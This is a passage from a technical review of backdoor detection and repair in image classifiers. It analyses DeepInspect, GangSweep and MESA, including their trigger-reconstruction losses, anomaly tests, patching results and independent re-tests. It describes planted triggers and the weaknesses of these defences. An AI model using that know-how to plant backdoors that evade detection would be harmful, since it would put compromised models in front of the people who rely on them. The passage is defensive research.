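The second term is the adversarial term from ordinary GANs, where it pushes the discriminator's score for a generated image towards "real". Chen and colleagues include it so that the suspect model cannot distinguish the altered image from the original. But a classifier has no output for "real", and they don't specify which of its probabilities they push towards 1. If they push the target class's probability, the second term repeats the first in another form.

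The third term is a hinge on the pattern's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The term is zero until the norm reaches a threshold $c$, then increases linearly. For example, suppose a 32×32 colour image has values from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 30. A white 3×3 square on a black corner changes 27 values by 1 each, so its norm is 27 and the term is zero. A tint that changes every value in the image by 0.1 has a norm of about 307, so the term is about 277. Neural Cleanse penalises masks of any size, so its search keeps shrinking patterns that are already small.

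Chen and colleagues choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the generated triggers have an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 95%. They also write that the generator learns the probability distribution of the triggers, but the loss can't ensure this. None of its terms depends on variety, so any variety in the output is a by-product of training. If one pattern has the lowest loss for "airplane", a generator that outputs that pattern for every $z$ minimizes the loss, even if the model responds to a thousand others.

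### A one-sided test for small triggers

The trained generator produces triggers for each class, and the defender compares their sizes by using the hinge term as a score. The scores are informative only if the threshold $c$ is low enough, because every class whose triggers are smaller than $c$ scores 0.

As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small trigger is a sign that a class is the backdoor's target, but DeepInspect measures the spread differently. It computes the median absolute deviation using only the classes that score below the median, so that classes with very large triggers cannot inflate it. Suppose ten classes have scores of 30, 60, 75, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 150. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index for the smallest is 1.95, just below the cutoff of 2. In DeepInspect, the five scores below the median of 95 lie 65, 35, 20, 15 and 5 away from it. The median of those distances is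 20, or 29.7 after multiplying by 1.4826, so the index is 65 / 29.7 = 2.19 and DeepInspect would flag the class.

Chen and colleagues call the result the deviation factor and also use a cutoff of 2, which they equate with a 5% significance level. For a one-sided test on normally distributed scores, the level is closer to 2.3%, and it applies to each class separately, as with Neural Cleanse. A clean model with 1,000 independent classes would then have about 23 above the cutoff by chance. Their clean 1,000-class model had none, so the scores cannot have been close to normal, and 5% is not a usable estimate of the false-alarm rate.

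The main tests, each repeated ten times, covered five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had a deviation factor above 2, and all the clean ones were below it. The table also gives the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) before and after patching.

| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Deviation factor | ASR before patching | ASR after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
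| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4×4 white square | 3.59 | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4×4 white square | 3.15 | 98.9% | 8.8% |
| Photographs (ResNet-18) | 1,000 | 40×40 pixels | 3.82 | 98.3% | 9.4% |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | about 7% of the image | 6.91 | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | about 7% of the image | 6.68 | 97.4% | 8.9% |

Chen and colleagues also tried a backdoor with several target classes. They stamped the same 4×4 square on digits but gave each stamped image a label drawn at random from a set of three, five or seven classes. They report that DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five target classes, but they don't claim this for seven. An outlier test could hardly succeed with seven targets out of ten classes, because the median score would belong to a target class. The generator also has a harder task in all three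 cases, because a model trained on random labels spreads its probability over several classes, and even the planted trigger cannot reliably produce any one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the first loss term to accept any class in a set.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three of these tests, but Chen and colleagues ran it on the inverted images, which it was not designed for. Given clean data, DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse performed about equally well. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) rates DeepInspect's detection as apparently worse than Neural Cleanse's and attributes this to the missing training data.

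DeepInspect did much worse in an independent test. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a common platform for backdoor attacks and defences and used it to test DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, with ten backdoored models for each. DeepInspect's average anomaly score for the target class was between 0.01 and 0.76, below the cutoff for every attack. Neural Cleanse's was above 2 for six of the eight. DeepInspect had detected the plain square trigger without error in its own paper, but here it scored 0.54 on that trigger, compared with 3.08 for Neural Cleanse.

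Pang and colleagues also measured how well the recovered trigger's position matched the planted one. They divided the number of pixels the two masks share by the number in at least one of them. Two nine-pixel squares with four pixels in common score 4/14, or 0.29. DeepInspect scored between 0.06 and 0.30, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.55 on the plain square. DeepInspect's mask for that square had a norm of 9.65, close to the planted trigger's 9, so it was about the right size but mostly in the wrong place.

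The large difference between the two sets of results is hard to explain. Pang and colleagues tested their own implementation of DeepInspect. Their settings include a 10% sample of the dataset, which suggests that the generator trained on real images, and this should have made its task easier. Chen and colleagues varied the trigger size and the number of target classes, but they do not report how the results change with the threshold $c$ or the two weights, so the method may be sensitive to those settings.

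DeepInspect saves time on models with many classes because it trains one generator instead of running a search for each class. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast on the ten-class model and 1.2 times as fast on the 43-class one. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622, using an auto-encoder to shrink the patterns it had to generate. The same group's later paper, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still lists the significant increase in runtime for large models as a drawback.

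### Patching without real images

Chen and colleagues reuse the generator to remove the backdoor. They stamp generated triggers for the detected target class on 15% of the inverted images, keep each image's original label, and retrain the model for ten passes on the stamped and unstamped images. The planted trigger's attack success rate fell from 97–100% to 7–10% (see the table), and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most one percentage point.

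This repair uses no real inputs, which is DeepInspect's main addition to Neural Cleanse. But on the 1,000-class model, about one in eleven stamped photographs was still classified as the attacker's class after the repair. All five patched models had deviation factors between 1.42 and 1.82, so they would pass DeepInspect's own inspection even though the backdoor still works some of the time. With clean data, Chen and colleagues could lower the attack success rate to about 3%.

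Some of the difference may come from substitute images of the target class that contain the planted trigger. Chen and colleagues do not check whether any do.

### Why DeepInspect is not strictly black-box

DeepInspect describes its method as black-box in its title. It assumes a defender who knows the image size and the number of classes and can see the model's class probabilities, and it argues that recovering the trigger takes no information about the model's internals. It also suggests running the method as a service that needs only API access to the model.

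The training procedure does need it. Write $w$ for the generator's weights and $\Delta = G(z,t)$ for the pattern. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_{\!w} L = \left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\!\Delta} L$$

The first factor involves only the generator, which belongs to the defender. The second is how much the loss changes with each value of the pattern. Because the loss is computed from the suspect model's output on the pattern, calculating this factor exactly requires the model's weights. Freezing the weights prevents training from changing them, but every backward step still reads them. Model inversion by gradient descent also requires access to the weights.

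Chen and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse for needing white-box access, but their own method, DeepInspect, relies on the same gradient. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) points out that DeepInspect is not strictly black-box because it needs the model's parameters to train its generator. The survey by Guo and colleagues still calls both DeepInspect and GangSweep black-box, although GangSweep also trains its generator through the suspect model.

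A defender who can see the model's class probabilities could estimate the missing factor by querying the model. Changing one value at a time on a 32×32 colour image takes 3,072 extra queries per image for every training step. Other estimates need fewer queries, but the DeepInspect paper does not describe using any. As published, the method is data-free but requires the model's weights.

### GangSweep: a pattern for each image

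GangSweep's generator takes a photograph $x$ as input, rather than noise or a class, and outputs a pattern $G(x)$ of the same size, which the defender adds to the photograph. Zhu and colleagues train a separate generator for each class, so the computation grows with the number of classes, as it does in Neural Cleanse.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender has no training data but has a small set of clean, correctly labelled validation photographs. The defender uses these to train GangSweep's generators, decide whether the model is backdoored and patch it. GangSweep is therefore not data-free, although Zhu and colleagues stress in the abstract that it does not need the training data.

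For a target class $t$, the generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert G(x)\rVert_2 \;+\; \alpha\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} p_i(x') - p_t(x'),\ 0\Big), \qquad x' = x+G(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The second term is the margin by which the target class is losing. If the model gives an altered photograph of a car 70% for "car" and 10% for "deer", the term for "deer" is 0.6. Once "deer" is ahead it is 0, and only the size penalty remains. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 2. After that, it drops to ½ whenever the size penalty is the larger of the two terms and returns to 2 whenever the margin is. Fewer than 15 passes over the images are enough.

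Zhu and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with a triangle in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "8" as the target class. For "8", the generator produced nearly the same pattern from an image of a 2 as from an image of a 6, and both resembled the triangle. For "0", which had no trigger, the two patterns looked different from each other and much more random.

### Why the patterns look like triggers

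Zhu and colleagues explain this with the data manifold, the thin region that real images occupy in the space of all possible pixel values. They say an ordinary adversarial perturbation looks like noise because it pushes an image off the manifold, where the model's answers are unreliable in many directions. The trigger, by contrast, is part of the manifold around the target class because the model saw it during training. Their generator compresses the photograph to a short internal description before it builds the pattern, which they argue restricts it to patterns close to the manifold, including the trigger.

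The main evidence is a comparison on a CIFAR-10 model with a white 3×3 square as the trigger and "deer" as the target class. Three standard methods for making adversarial perturbations, each of which works on one photograph at a time, were applied to two photographs of cars. Each method produced different noise for the two cars. The generator produced similar patterns for both, and these resembled the square.

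The comparison changes both the method and the number of images it has to work on. The standard methods only had to change the model's answer for a single car, which many small perturbations can do. The generator's weights had to work for the whole validation set, and a pattern that works on every image is more likely to be the trigger. Neural Cleanse also has to find a pattern that works across images, but it does so without a generator, by fitting one mask to many images. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it largely recovered a single planted trigger, though slightly out of place. Fitting to a shared set of images could therefore account for most of the effect. Fitting a plain pattern, without a generator, to the same images with the same loss would have separated the two explanations.

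The size limits also differed. Zhu and colleagues capped the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of the standard methods' patterns at 0.1, while the generator had a penalty on size but no cap. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 square has a norm of √27, or about 5.2, on a black corner and about 2.6 on mid-grey. The standard methods therefore could not have returned the square at full strength, even if it had been the best answer.

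Further evidence comes from plots of the loss around each method's solution. The plots show a wide flat area for Neural Cleanse and a better-defined valley for GangSweep, particularly when the model has several triggers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse stops wherever it first reaches the flat area, while GangSweep is more likely to find the global minimum. But the two methods minimise different losses over different variables, and a well-defined valley does not show that the planted trigger lies at its bottom.

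The experiments show that a generator trained on many images can produce consistent, trigger-like patterns for the target class and varied patterns for clean classes. They don't measure how far any pattern lies from the manifold, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

### Three statistics in place of size

GangSweep detects backdoors by this consistency, not by comparing pattern sizes. It computes three statistics for each possible target class.

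The first is persistence. The defender generates a pattern from one photograph of a truck, adds it to other photographs of trucks, and counts how often the model assigns them to the target class. A trigger should also work on the other photographs, but a perturbation made for one photograph often will not. The model passes if persistence is below 90% for every class.

The other two use logits, the raw class scores. Shift variance measures how much the change in logits varies from image to image. It should be low for a trigger, which affects every image in much the same way. Shift distance is the highest logit after adding the pattern minus the highest logit before. If an image of a truck has a highest logit of 9, for "truck", and the altered image has a highest logit of 16, for "airplane", the shift distance is 7. A trigger should make the model more confident than it was about the unaltered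 image, while a perturbation for a clean class is just strong enough to change the answer.

For each class, the defender measures how many robust standard deviations each statistic lies from the median across classes, then averages the two results. Low variance and high distance raise this average, and the defender takes a class that averages above 2 to be the target. On the four datasets for which Zhu and colleagues chart this index, it was above 2 for the backdoored model and below 2 for the clean one.

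They also show which classes each statistic would flag alone:

| Model | Planted triggers | True target | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 | none | 1 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 | none | 4 |

The combination identified the target class each time. Shift variance alone never did, and on the traffic signs it indicated a wrong class. The combination's success seems to have come mostly from persistence and shift distance.

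Testing for persistence alone flagged three clean CIFAR-10 classes as well as the target class, so a pattern that transfers between images does not prove there is a backdoor.

### Several triggers for one class

Neural Cleanse returns one pattern per search, so it can miss triggers when a class has several. Zhu and colleagues designed GangSweep for such models. They planted identical white squares in several corners of the image, all as triggers for the same class. In one version, the attacker stamped each training image with the left or right square at random, so that either one activated the backdoor. GangSweep's patterns showed both squares. Neural Cleanse found only one when the attacker had used both together, and in the random version it produced a mask in a different location.

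Zhu and colleagues credit the generator, but GangSweep and Neural Cleanse also penalise trigger size differently. Suppose two half-strength squares have the same effect on the model as one full-strength square. On a black background, a full-strength square of 27 values has an L1 norm of 27, and so do the two half-strength squares together, so using both doesn't reduce Neural Cleanse's penalty. Under GangSweep's L2 norm, the single square measures 5.2 and the faint pair 3.7, so the loss is lower when both corners are shown. Zhu and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse with an L2 penalty, which would have tested whether the choice of norm contributes to the difference in results.

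Finding two squares does not mean that the generator has learned all the triggers that work. It has no noise input, so it produces exactly one pattern for each photograph, and nothing in the loss makes it produce different triggers for different photographs.

A pattern that covers every corner is enough for patching. Zhu and colleagues retrained each model for three passes on clean validation images and correctly labelled images stamped with the generated patterns. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% on CIFAR-10 models with one square, two squares, four squares, and the random left-or-right version. When they applied the triggers to horizontally flipped images, GangSweep's patch left an ASR of 0.6%, compared with 74.9% for Neural Cleanse's.

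On the three datasets with small images, patching reduced the attack success rate of a single trigger from about 99% to between 0.15% and 0.44%. Patching was less effective on the two models with large images, where the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.6% for faces and from 76.8% to 9.6% for the ten ImageNet classes. The ImageNet model had a stealthier backdoor, which worked on only one source class and was planted with poisoned images that kept their correct labels.

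The figures for large images may also be too favorable. Zhu and colleagues retrained these two models on the entire validation sets, 2,622 and 1,000 images, and report test sets of the same sizes. If the validation and test sets contain the same images, they tested the patched models on the images used to patch them. Accuracy on the faces rose from 70.8% to 80.6% after patching, which is consistent with such an overlap.

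*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested GangSweep as a competitor to its own method. GangSweep identified 99% of the target classes when the trigger was a small square on digit images, but only 56% to 81% in six other settings. One of these was a digit model with two triggers that led to different classes. In that setting, GangSweep identified 78% of the target classes and Neural Cleanse 89%, but GangSweep's patterns caused misclassification 99% of the time, compared with 69% for Neural Cleanse's.

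The face results in that study are harder to reconcile with the manifold explanation. The attacker had laid a coloured square over the facial features. GangSweep's recovered pattern caused misclassification 97% of the time but differed from the planted trigger by an average of 0.56 per pixel, compared with 0.15 for Neural Cleanse. Sun and colleagues observe that the older methods tend to reconstruct facial features instead of the trigger. Facial features also lie on the data manifold, so keeping a generator close to it would not stop the generator from reconstructing them.

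## Modelling all working triggers with a mutual-information estimator

Qiao and colleagues planted one 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and searched for it by gradient descent many times, changing only the random seed. The searches returned many different patches, which formed a continuous region in the space of possible patches. Many had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the planted trigger. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the model generalised the trigger during training, much as it generalises from the trucks in its training set to other trucks.

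The valid trigger distribution is the distribution of all patterns that activate the backdoor, and the planted trigger is a single point in it. If the distribution is wide, a recovered pattern may be far from the planted trigger, and patching the model with that pattern may leave the planted trigger working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region in the network's internal features, so any input change that moves the features into that region works as a trigger.

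Qiao and colleagues therefore try to cover the whole distribution of working triggers with generators, then patch the model using the triggers generated. Their algorithm, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), has a loss that explicitly rewards variety, unlike the losses of DeepInspect and GangSweep.

### Why a GAN cannot learn the distribution

A GAN needs examples to learn from, and nobody has a set of working triggers. Even the attacker has only the planted trigger and does not know which other patterns work. The lack of examples also rules out a variational autoencoder (VAE), another common generative model, which learns to compress examples into short codes and rebuild them.

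A defender could look for examples by testing random patches, but very few work. If one in a trillion did, finding 1,000 examples would take about 10<sup>15</sup> tests. A Markov chain is more efficient. It starts from a working patch, makes small random changes, and mostly keeps the ones that still work. But when a distribution consists of several separate clusters, a chain that moves in small steps is exponentially unlikely to cross the gap between two distant ones, as Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) explain in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*. Qiao and colleagues consider both approaches impractical for patches with many values.

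Repeating the gradient search produces working patches, but each requires a separate search. A GAN trained on these patches would learn to generate the patterns at which gradient descent tends to stop, and its training examples might never include other working patterns.

### A staircase of nested sets

What the defender does have is a way to score any patch. Let $F(\Delta)$ be the ASR of patch $\Delta$, and let $q(\Delta)$ be the density of the valid trigger distribution. No process ever drew triggers from $q$, so its density is a matter of definition. Qiao and colleagues assume only that a higher ASR means a higher density:

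$$F(\Delta) = \varphi\big(q(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is a strictly increasing function that the defender may choose. In the simplest case density is proportional to ASR, so a patch that works on 80% of images is twice as likely as one that works on 40%.

MESA approximates $F$ with a staircase. It sets $N$ thresholds $\beta_i = i/N$, and for each one considers the set of patches that exceed it:

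$$S_i = \{\Delta : F(\Delta) > \beta_i\}$$

The sets are nested, because any patch with an ASR above 0.8 is also above 0.5. For each non-empty set, MESA trains a separate generator $G_i$ to have the highest possible entropy while producing only patches from that set.

On a set of finite volume, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so an ideal generator would produce every patch in $S_i$ equally often. If $V_i$ is the volume of $S_i$, the generator's density $p_i$ is $1/V_i$ inside the set and 0 outside, and its entropy is $\ln V_i$.

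To draw a patch from the combined model, the defender picks one of the generators at random and runs it. The probability of picking generator $i$ is proportional to a weight $w_i$. If density is proportional to ASR, the weight is

$$w_i = e^{h(G_i(Z))} = V_i$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a continuous quantity and $Z$ is the random input to the generator.

The proof that this works is short. Inside $S_i$, the weight times the density is $V_i \times 1/V_i = 1$, and outside it is 0. Adding these products over all the generators therefore counts how many thresholds a patch exceeds. With ten thresholds, a patch with an ASR of 0.62 exceeds the six from 0.1 to 0.6, and dividing by ten gives 0.6. In general,

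$$\Big|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,p_i(\Delta) \;-\; F(\Delta)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}$$

so the error goes to zero as the number of thresholds grows.

For other choices of $\varphi$, Qiao and colleagues multiply each weight by the slope of the inverse function $\varphi^{-1}$ at $\beta_i$, which gives the steps different heights. The sum of the steps up to $F(\Delta)$ then approximates $\varphi^{-1}(F(\Delta))$, which is $q(\Delta)$, up to a constant factor. They require $\varphi$ to have a minimum slope so that no step is infinitely high.

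The argument assumes that every generator is uniform on its set. Training can only approximate this.

### An example with one pixel

Suppose the trigger is a single grey pixel in a known position, so a pattern is just a brightness $b$ between 0 and 1. The attacker trained the model with a brightness of 0.45, but the model responds most strongly at 0.6. The ASR is 100% there and falls in a straight line to zero at 0.2 and at 1:

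$$F(b) = 1 - \frac{|b-0.6|}{0.4} \qquad \text{for } 0.2\le b\le 1$$

The planted trigger then has an ASR of 62.5%. With $N = 4$ the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. No pattern can exceed the last one, which leaves three generators:

| Threshold | Brightnesses that exceed it | Length of the interval | Generator's density | Probability of picking the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1/2 |
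| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 5 | 1/6 |

In each row, the last two columns multiply to 0.83, so every generator adds the same density over the range it covers. The mixture has a density of 0.83 at a brightness of 0.35, 1.67 at 0.45 and 2.5 at 0.6. A distribution exactly proportional to the ASR would have densities of 0.94, 1.56 and 2.5 at the same points. If the defender picked each generator equally often, the densities would be 0.56, 1.39 and 3.06, and strong patterns would appear too often.

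The planted brightness of 0.45 is in the first two sets but not the third. A defender who used only the top generator would therefore recover triggers stronger than the attacker's but miss the one the attacker planted. Qiao and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold may make the recovered distribution too sparse or too narrow to cover the planted trigger.

The exact weights are less useful for real patches. In the example, the widest interval is three times as long as the narrowest. If the same ratio held for each of the 27 values in a 3×3 colour patch, the widest set would have 3<sup>27</sup> (about 7.6 trillion) times the volume of the narrowest. The mixture would then match the distribution but draw almost every patch from the generator with the lowest threshold, so most of its patches would be weak.

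Qiao and colleagues don't use these weights in practice. They pick the thresholds 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 by hand, and either use one generator or mix all three about equally. This gives the defender stronger patches, but the convergence proof doesn't apply to it.

### Estimating the entropy with a second network

Training each generator requires an estimate of the entropy of its patches. Qiao and colleagues instead estimate the mutual information between the patch $X$ and the noise $Z$. The generator is deterministic (the same noise always gives the same patch), so they set the conditional entropy $h(X\mid Z)$ to 0, which makes the mutual information equal to the entropy. They use the mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*.

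MINE compares two ways of pairing patches with noise. In the first, written $P$, each patch comes with the noise that produced it. In the second, $Q$, each patch comes with unrelated noise. If the noise had no effect on the patch, the two distributions would be identical. The mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$I(X;Z) = D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

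where $p$ and $q$ here are the densities of the two kinds of pair. Neither density is available, but the divergence has a lower bound that needs only samples. For any function $T$ that assigns a number to each pair, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big]$$

To see why the inequality holds, let $Q_T$ be the distribution with density $q\,e^{T}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}]$. Subtracting the right side from the left gives $D(P\,\|\,Q_T)$, and a divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when $T$ is $\ln(p/q)$ plus any constant.

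Take again the generator whose noise has four equally likely values, each giving a different patch, so that the mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Of the 16 possible combinations of patch and noise, four are true pairs. If $T$ is 0 everywhere, the bound is 0. If $T$ is 1 on true pairs and −1 on the others, the bound is

$$1 - \ln\!\left(\tfrac14 e^{1} + \tfrac34 e^{-1}\right) = 1.05$$

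With 2 and −2 it is 1.33. The better $T$ separates true pairs from false ones, the closer the bound comes to the true value.

In MINE, $T$ is a neural network, called the statistics network, that takes a patch and a noise vector and returns one number. In each training step, Belghazi and colleagues take a batch of true pairs, shuffle the noise to make false pairs, and adjust the network's weights to raise the bound. Taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the gradients slightly, so they use a running average over many batches to reduce the bias.

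MESA trains the statistics network and the generator together. For threshold $\beta_i$ the generator minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\hat I_T$$

where $\hat I_T$ is the current value of the bound and $\alpha$ is a weight. ASR has no useful gradient, so $F$ is replaced here by the probability that the suspect model gives the target class on stamped test images. The first term is a hinge, as in DeepInspect, but it applies to the patch's success instead of its size. It is zero for any patch above the threshold, and then only the reward for variety affects the generator.

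The weight $\alpha$ sets how much success the generator can trade for variety. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one extra nat of estimated information offsets a shortfall of ten percentage points below the threshold. At $\alpha = 10$ and a threshold of 0.8, a gain of 0.08 nats offsets the shortfall of a patch that never works.

### The conditional entropy is not zero

Setting $h(X\mid Z)$ to 0 is correct for discrete quantities, such as the four patches above.

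Unlike discrete entropy, the entropy of continuous values can be negative. A uniform distribution over a region of volume $V$ has entropy $\ln V$, which is 0 for an interval of length 1 and −6.9 for one of length 0.001. As the interval shrinks to a point, the entropy goes to minus infinity. Given the noise $Z$, the patch $X$ is a single point, so $h(X\mid Z)$ is minus infinity and $I(X;Z)$ is infinite.

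Kumar and colleagues made the same substitution when they trained generators of ordinary images. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out the error.

This matters because an infinite quantity can't distinguish a varied generator from a nearly constant one. For example, suppose two generators each turn noise $z$, uniform between 0 and 1, into a single brightness value. The first outputs $z$ and covers the whole range. The second outputs $0.5 + 0.001z$, so its patches all look the same. Their entropies are 0 and −6.9, so maximising entropy would strongly favour the first.

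Both generators have the same mutual information between noise and output. For continuous quantities, mutual information is the highest value that any division into bins can give, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If we divide each generator's noise and output ranges into $n$ equal bins, the output bin always determines the noise bin, so the mutual information is $\ln n$ for both generators. This is 2.3 nats with ten bins and 13.8 with a million, and it grows without limit as $n$ increases.

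*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses a similar division to prove that the mutual information between a deep network's input and output is infinite when both are continuous. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove this for almost every choice of weights in deterministic networks with certain activation functions, including the leaky ReLU that MESA's generator uses.

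The discrete formula technically applies because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, but discrete entropy doesn't measure how different the patches are. Patches that differ only in the sixth decimal place count as fully distinct, so the nearly constant generator could still score about as well as the varied one.

One solution is to add a little Gaussian noise to the generator's output, as Geng and colleagues do. Knowing $z$ then no longer fixes the patch exactly. For a patch with $d$ values and added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the conditional entropy is

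$$h(X\mid Z) = \frac{d}{2}\,\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)$$

This is the same for every generator, so maximising the mutual information also maximises the entropy of the slightly blurred patches. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the first generator in the example has a mutual information of about 3.2 nats and the second has almost none.

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add noise inside the networks they study because mutual information is not meaningful in deterministic networks. Belghazi and colleagues had avoided this problem in their work on GANs by splitting the generator's input into two parts and measuring the output's mutual information with only one of them, so the other part kept the output random.

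### What the estimator does in practice

MESA still produces varied patches, probably because MINE is imprecise. The estimate comes from a finite network trained on finite batches, so it stays finite even though the true mutual information is infinite. For the nearly constant generator, the statistics network would have to learn that a brightness of 0.5003 goes with one noise value and 0.5007 with another, and networks do not easily learn such steep functions. The estimate rises much more readily when different noise gives clearly different patches, so the generator learns to produce those.

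The network's limited resolution therefore acts roughly like added noise, at a level nobody chose. The estimate can still be used to reward variety, but it doesn't measure the volume of a set, which MESA's exact weights depend on. An error of one nat multiplies a weight by 2.7.

Experiments on ordinary images also suggest that the reward works. Belghazi and colleagues trained GANs on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced 99 of them, while one with the mutual-information term produced all 1,000. Kumar and colleagues, who set the conditional entropy to 0 as MESA does, trained a generator that produced all 10,000 combinations of four digits.

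MINE can be unstable, however. In *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, Choi and Lee (2020) ran it on a simple problem with a known answer. With batches of 100, the estimate settled at the right value, but the outputs of the network $T$ kept drifting, because adding a constant to them does not change the bound. With batches of 32, the estimate diverged. False pairs appear only in the second term of the bound, and training kept pushing their outputs down.

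Choi and Lee fixed both problems with a penalty that holds the second term near a chosen value. Another variant clips $e^T$ to a fixed range, which makes the estimate steadier but less accurate. In their GAN experiments, Belghazi and colleagues limited the size of the gradient from the information term because mutual information has no upper limit.

Other estimators may suit the task better. Kumar and colleagues got better results with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. Liu and colleagues found that the InfoNCE estimator converged more smoothly and was more accurate than MINE on Gaussian data with known mutual information.

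McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' theorem on how many samples MINE needs. They also proved that no reliable lower bound on mutual information estimated from $N$ samples can exceed about $2\ln N + 5$ nats. This limit matters more for larger patches.

### Results on 51 patches

A 3×3 patch of black and white pixels has 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible patterns. Counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions of a pattern as the same pattern leaves 51. Qiao and colleagues planted each one in a separate CIFAR-10 model, with "airplane" as the target class.

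Qiao and colleagues first tested whether the information term has any effect. With the threshold at 0.8, they trained generators at three values of $\alpha$, drew 2,000 patches from each, and plotted them in two dimensions. At $\alpha = 0$ the patches gathered at a few points. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they spread out and still worked. At $\alpha = 10$ they spread much further, but their average ASR was low. They report that any value between 0.1 and 1 works acceptably.

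They also kept $\alpha$ at 0.1 and lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.5. Each time, the patches covered a wider area that included most of the area from the higher threshold, as expected, because any trigger that passes a higher threshold also passes a lower one. A two-dimensional plot can show that patches differ, but not whether the generator has covered all 27 dimensions of the set.

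To find the target class, the defender trains a generator for each class in turn and measures the attack success rate (ASR) of its patches. In all 51 models, the average ASR was at least 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for the other classes. A 3×3 patch is too small to make a model assign most images to a class with no backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares how large a pattern each class needs, but here the size is fixed, so the defender can compare success rates directly.

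For patching, Qiao and colleagues compared MESA with a baseline that imitates Neural Cleanse. The baseline searches for the pixel values of a single patch of known size and patches the model with the result. They ran it ten times on each model. In every case, they retrained the model for ten passes with patches stamped on about 1% of the images and the correct labels kept. They then measured the planted trigger's ASR on images not used for the search or the retraining.

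With MESA at a threshold of 0.9, the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 92% to an average of 3.4%, with a worst case of 5.9%. Patching with the planted trigger itself reduced the ASR to an average of 2.4%. The baseline did about as well as MESA on some triggers, but on others its results varied widely between runs, and in the worst run the planted trigger still worked on more than 51% of images.

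Choosing 0.9 this way requires the planted trigger, which a real defender would not have. Qiao and colleagues suggest mixing the generators in that case. With the mixture, or with any one of the three thresholds, the planted trigger's ASR was below 9.1% for all 51 patterns.

Only ten different patches from the mixture were used on each model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the generators. The baseline's ten runs also gave ten patches for each model, but Qiao and colleagues used them one at a time. Patching with all ten together would have shown whether repeated gradient searches provide enough variety without MESA.

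Random colours did not make the task harder. Qiao and colleagues tested ten randomly coloured patches on CIFAR-10 and ten more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For CIFAR-100, they also chose the target class at random. The ASR after patching averaged about 2%. They argue that black-and-white patches are the stricter test, since random colours would almost never produce an extreme pattern such as a solid black square.

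The plots of generated patches also show why a single recovered pattern can fail. For some triggers, the patches formed several separate groups, which one pattern cannot represent. For example, a model with a planted 3×3 checkerboard responded to the checkerboard, to its inverse with black and white swapped, and to some intermediate patterns.

The inverse may work because the attacker placed the checkerboard at random positions. Moving a checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps black and white in the six of nine pixels where the old and new positions overlap. A network that has learned to detect the checkerboard anywhere in the image may therefore respond to the inverse too.

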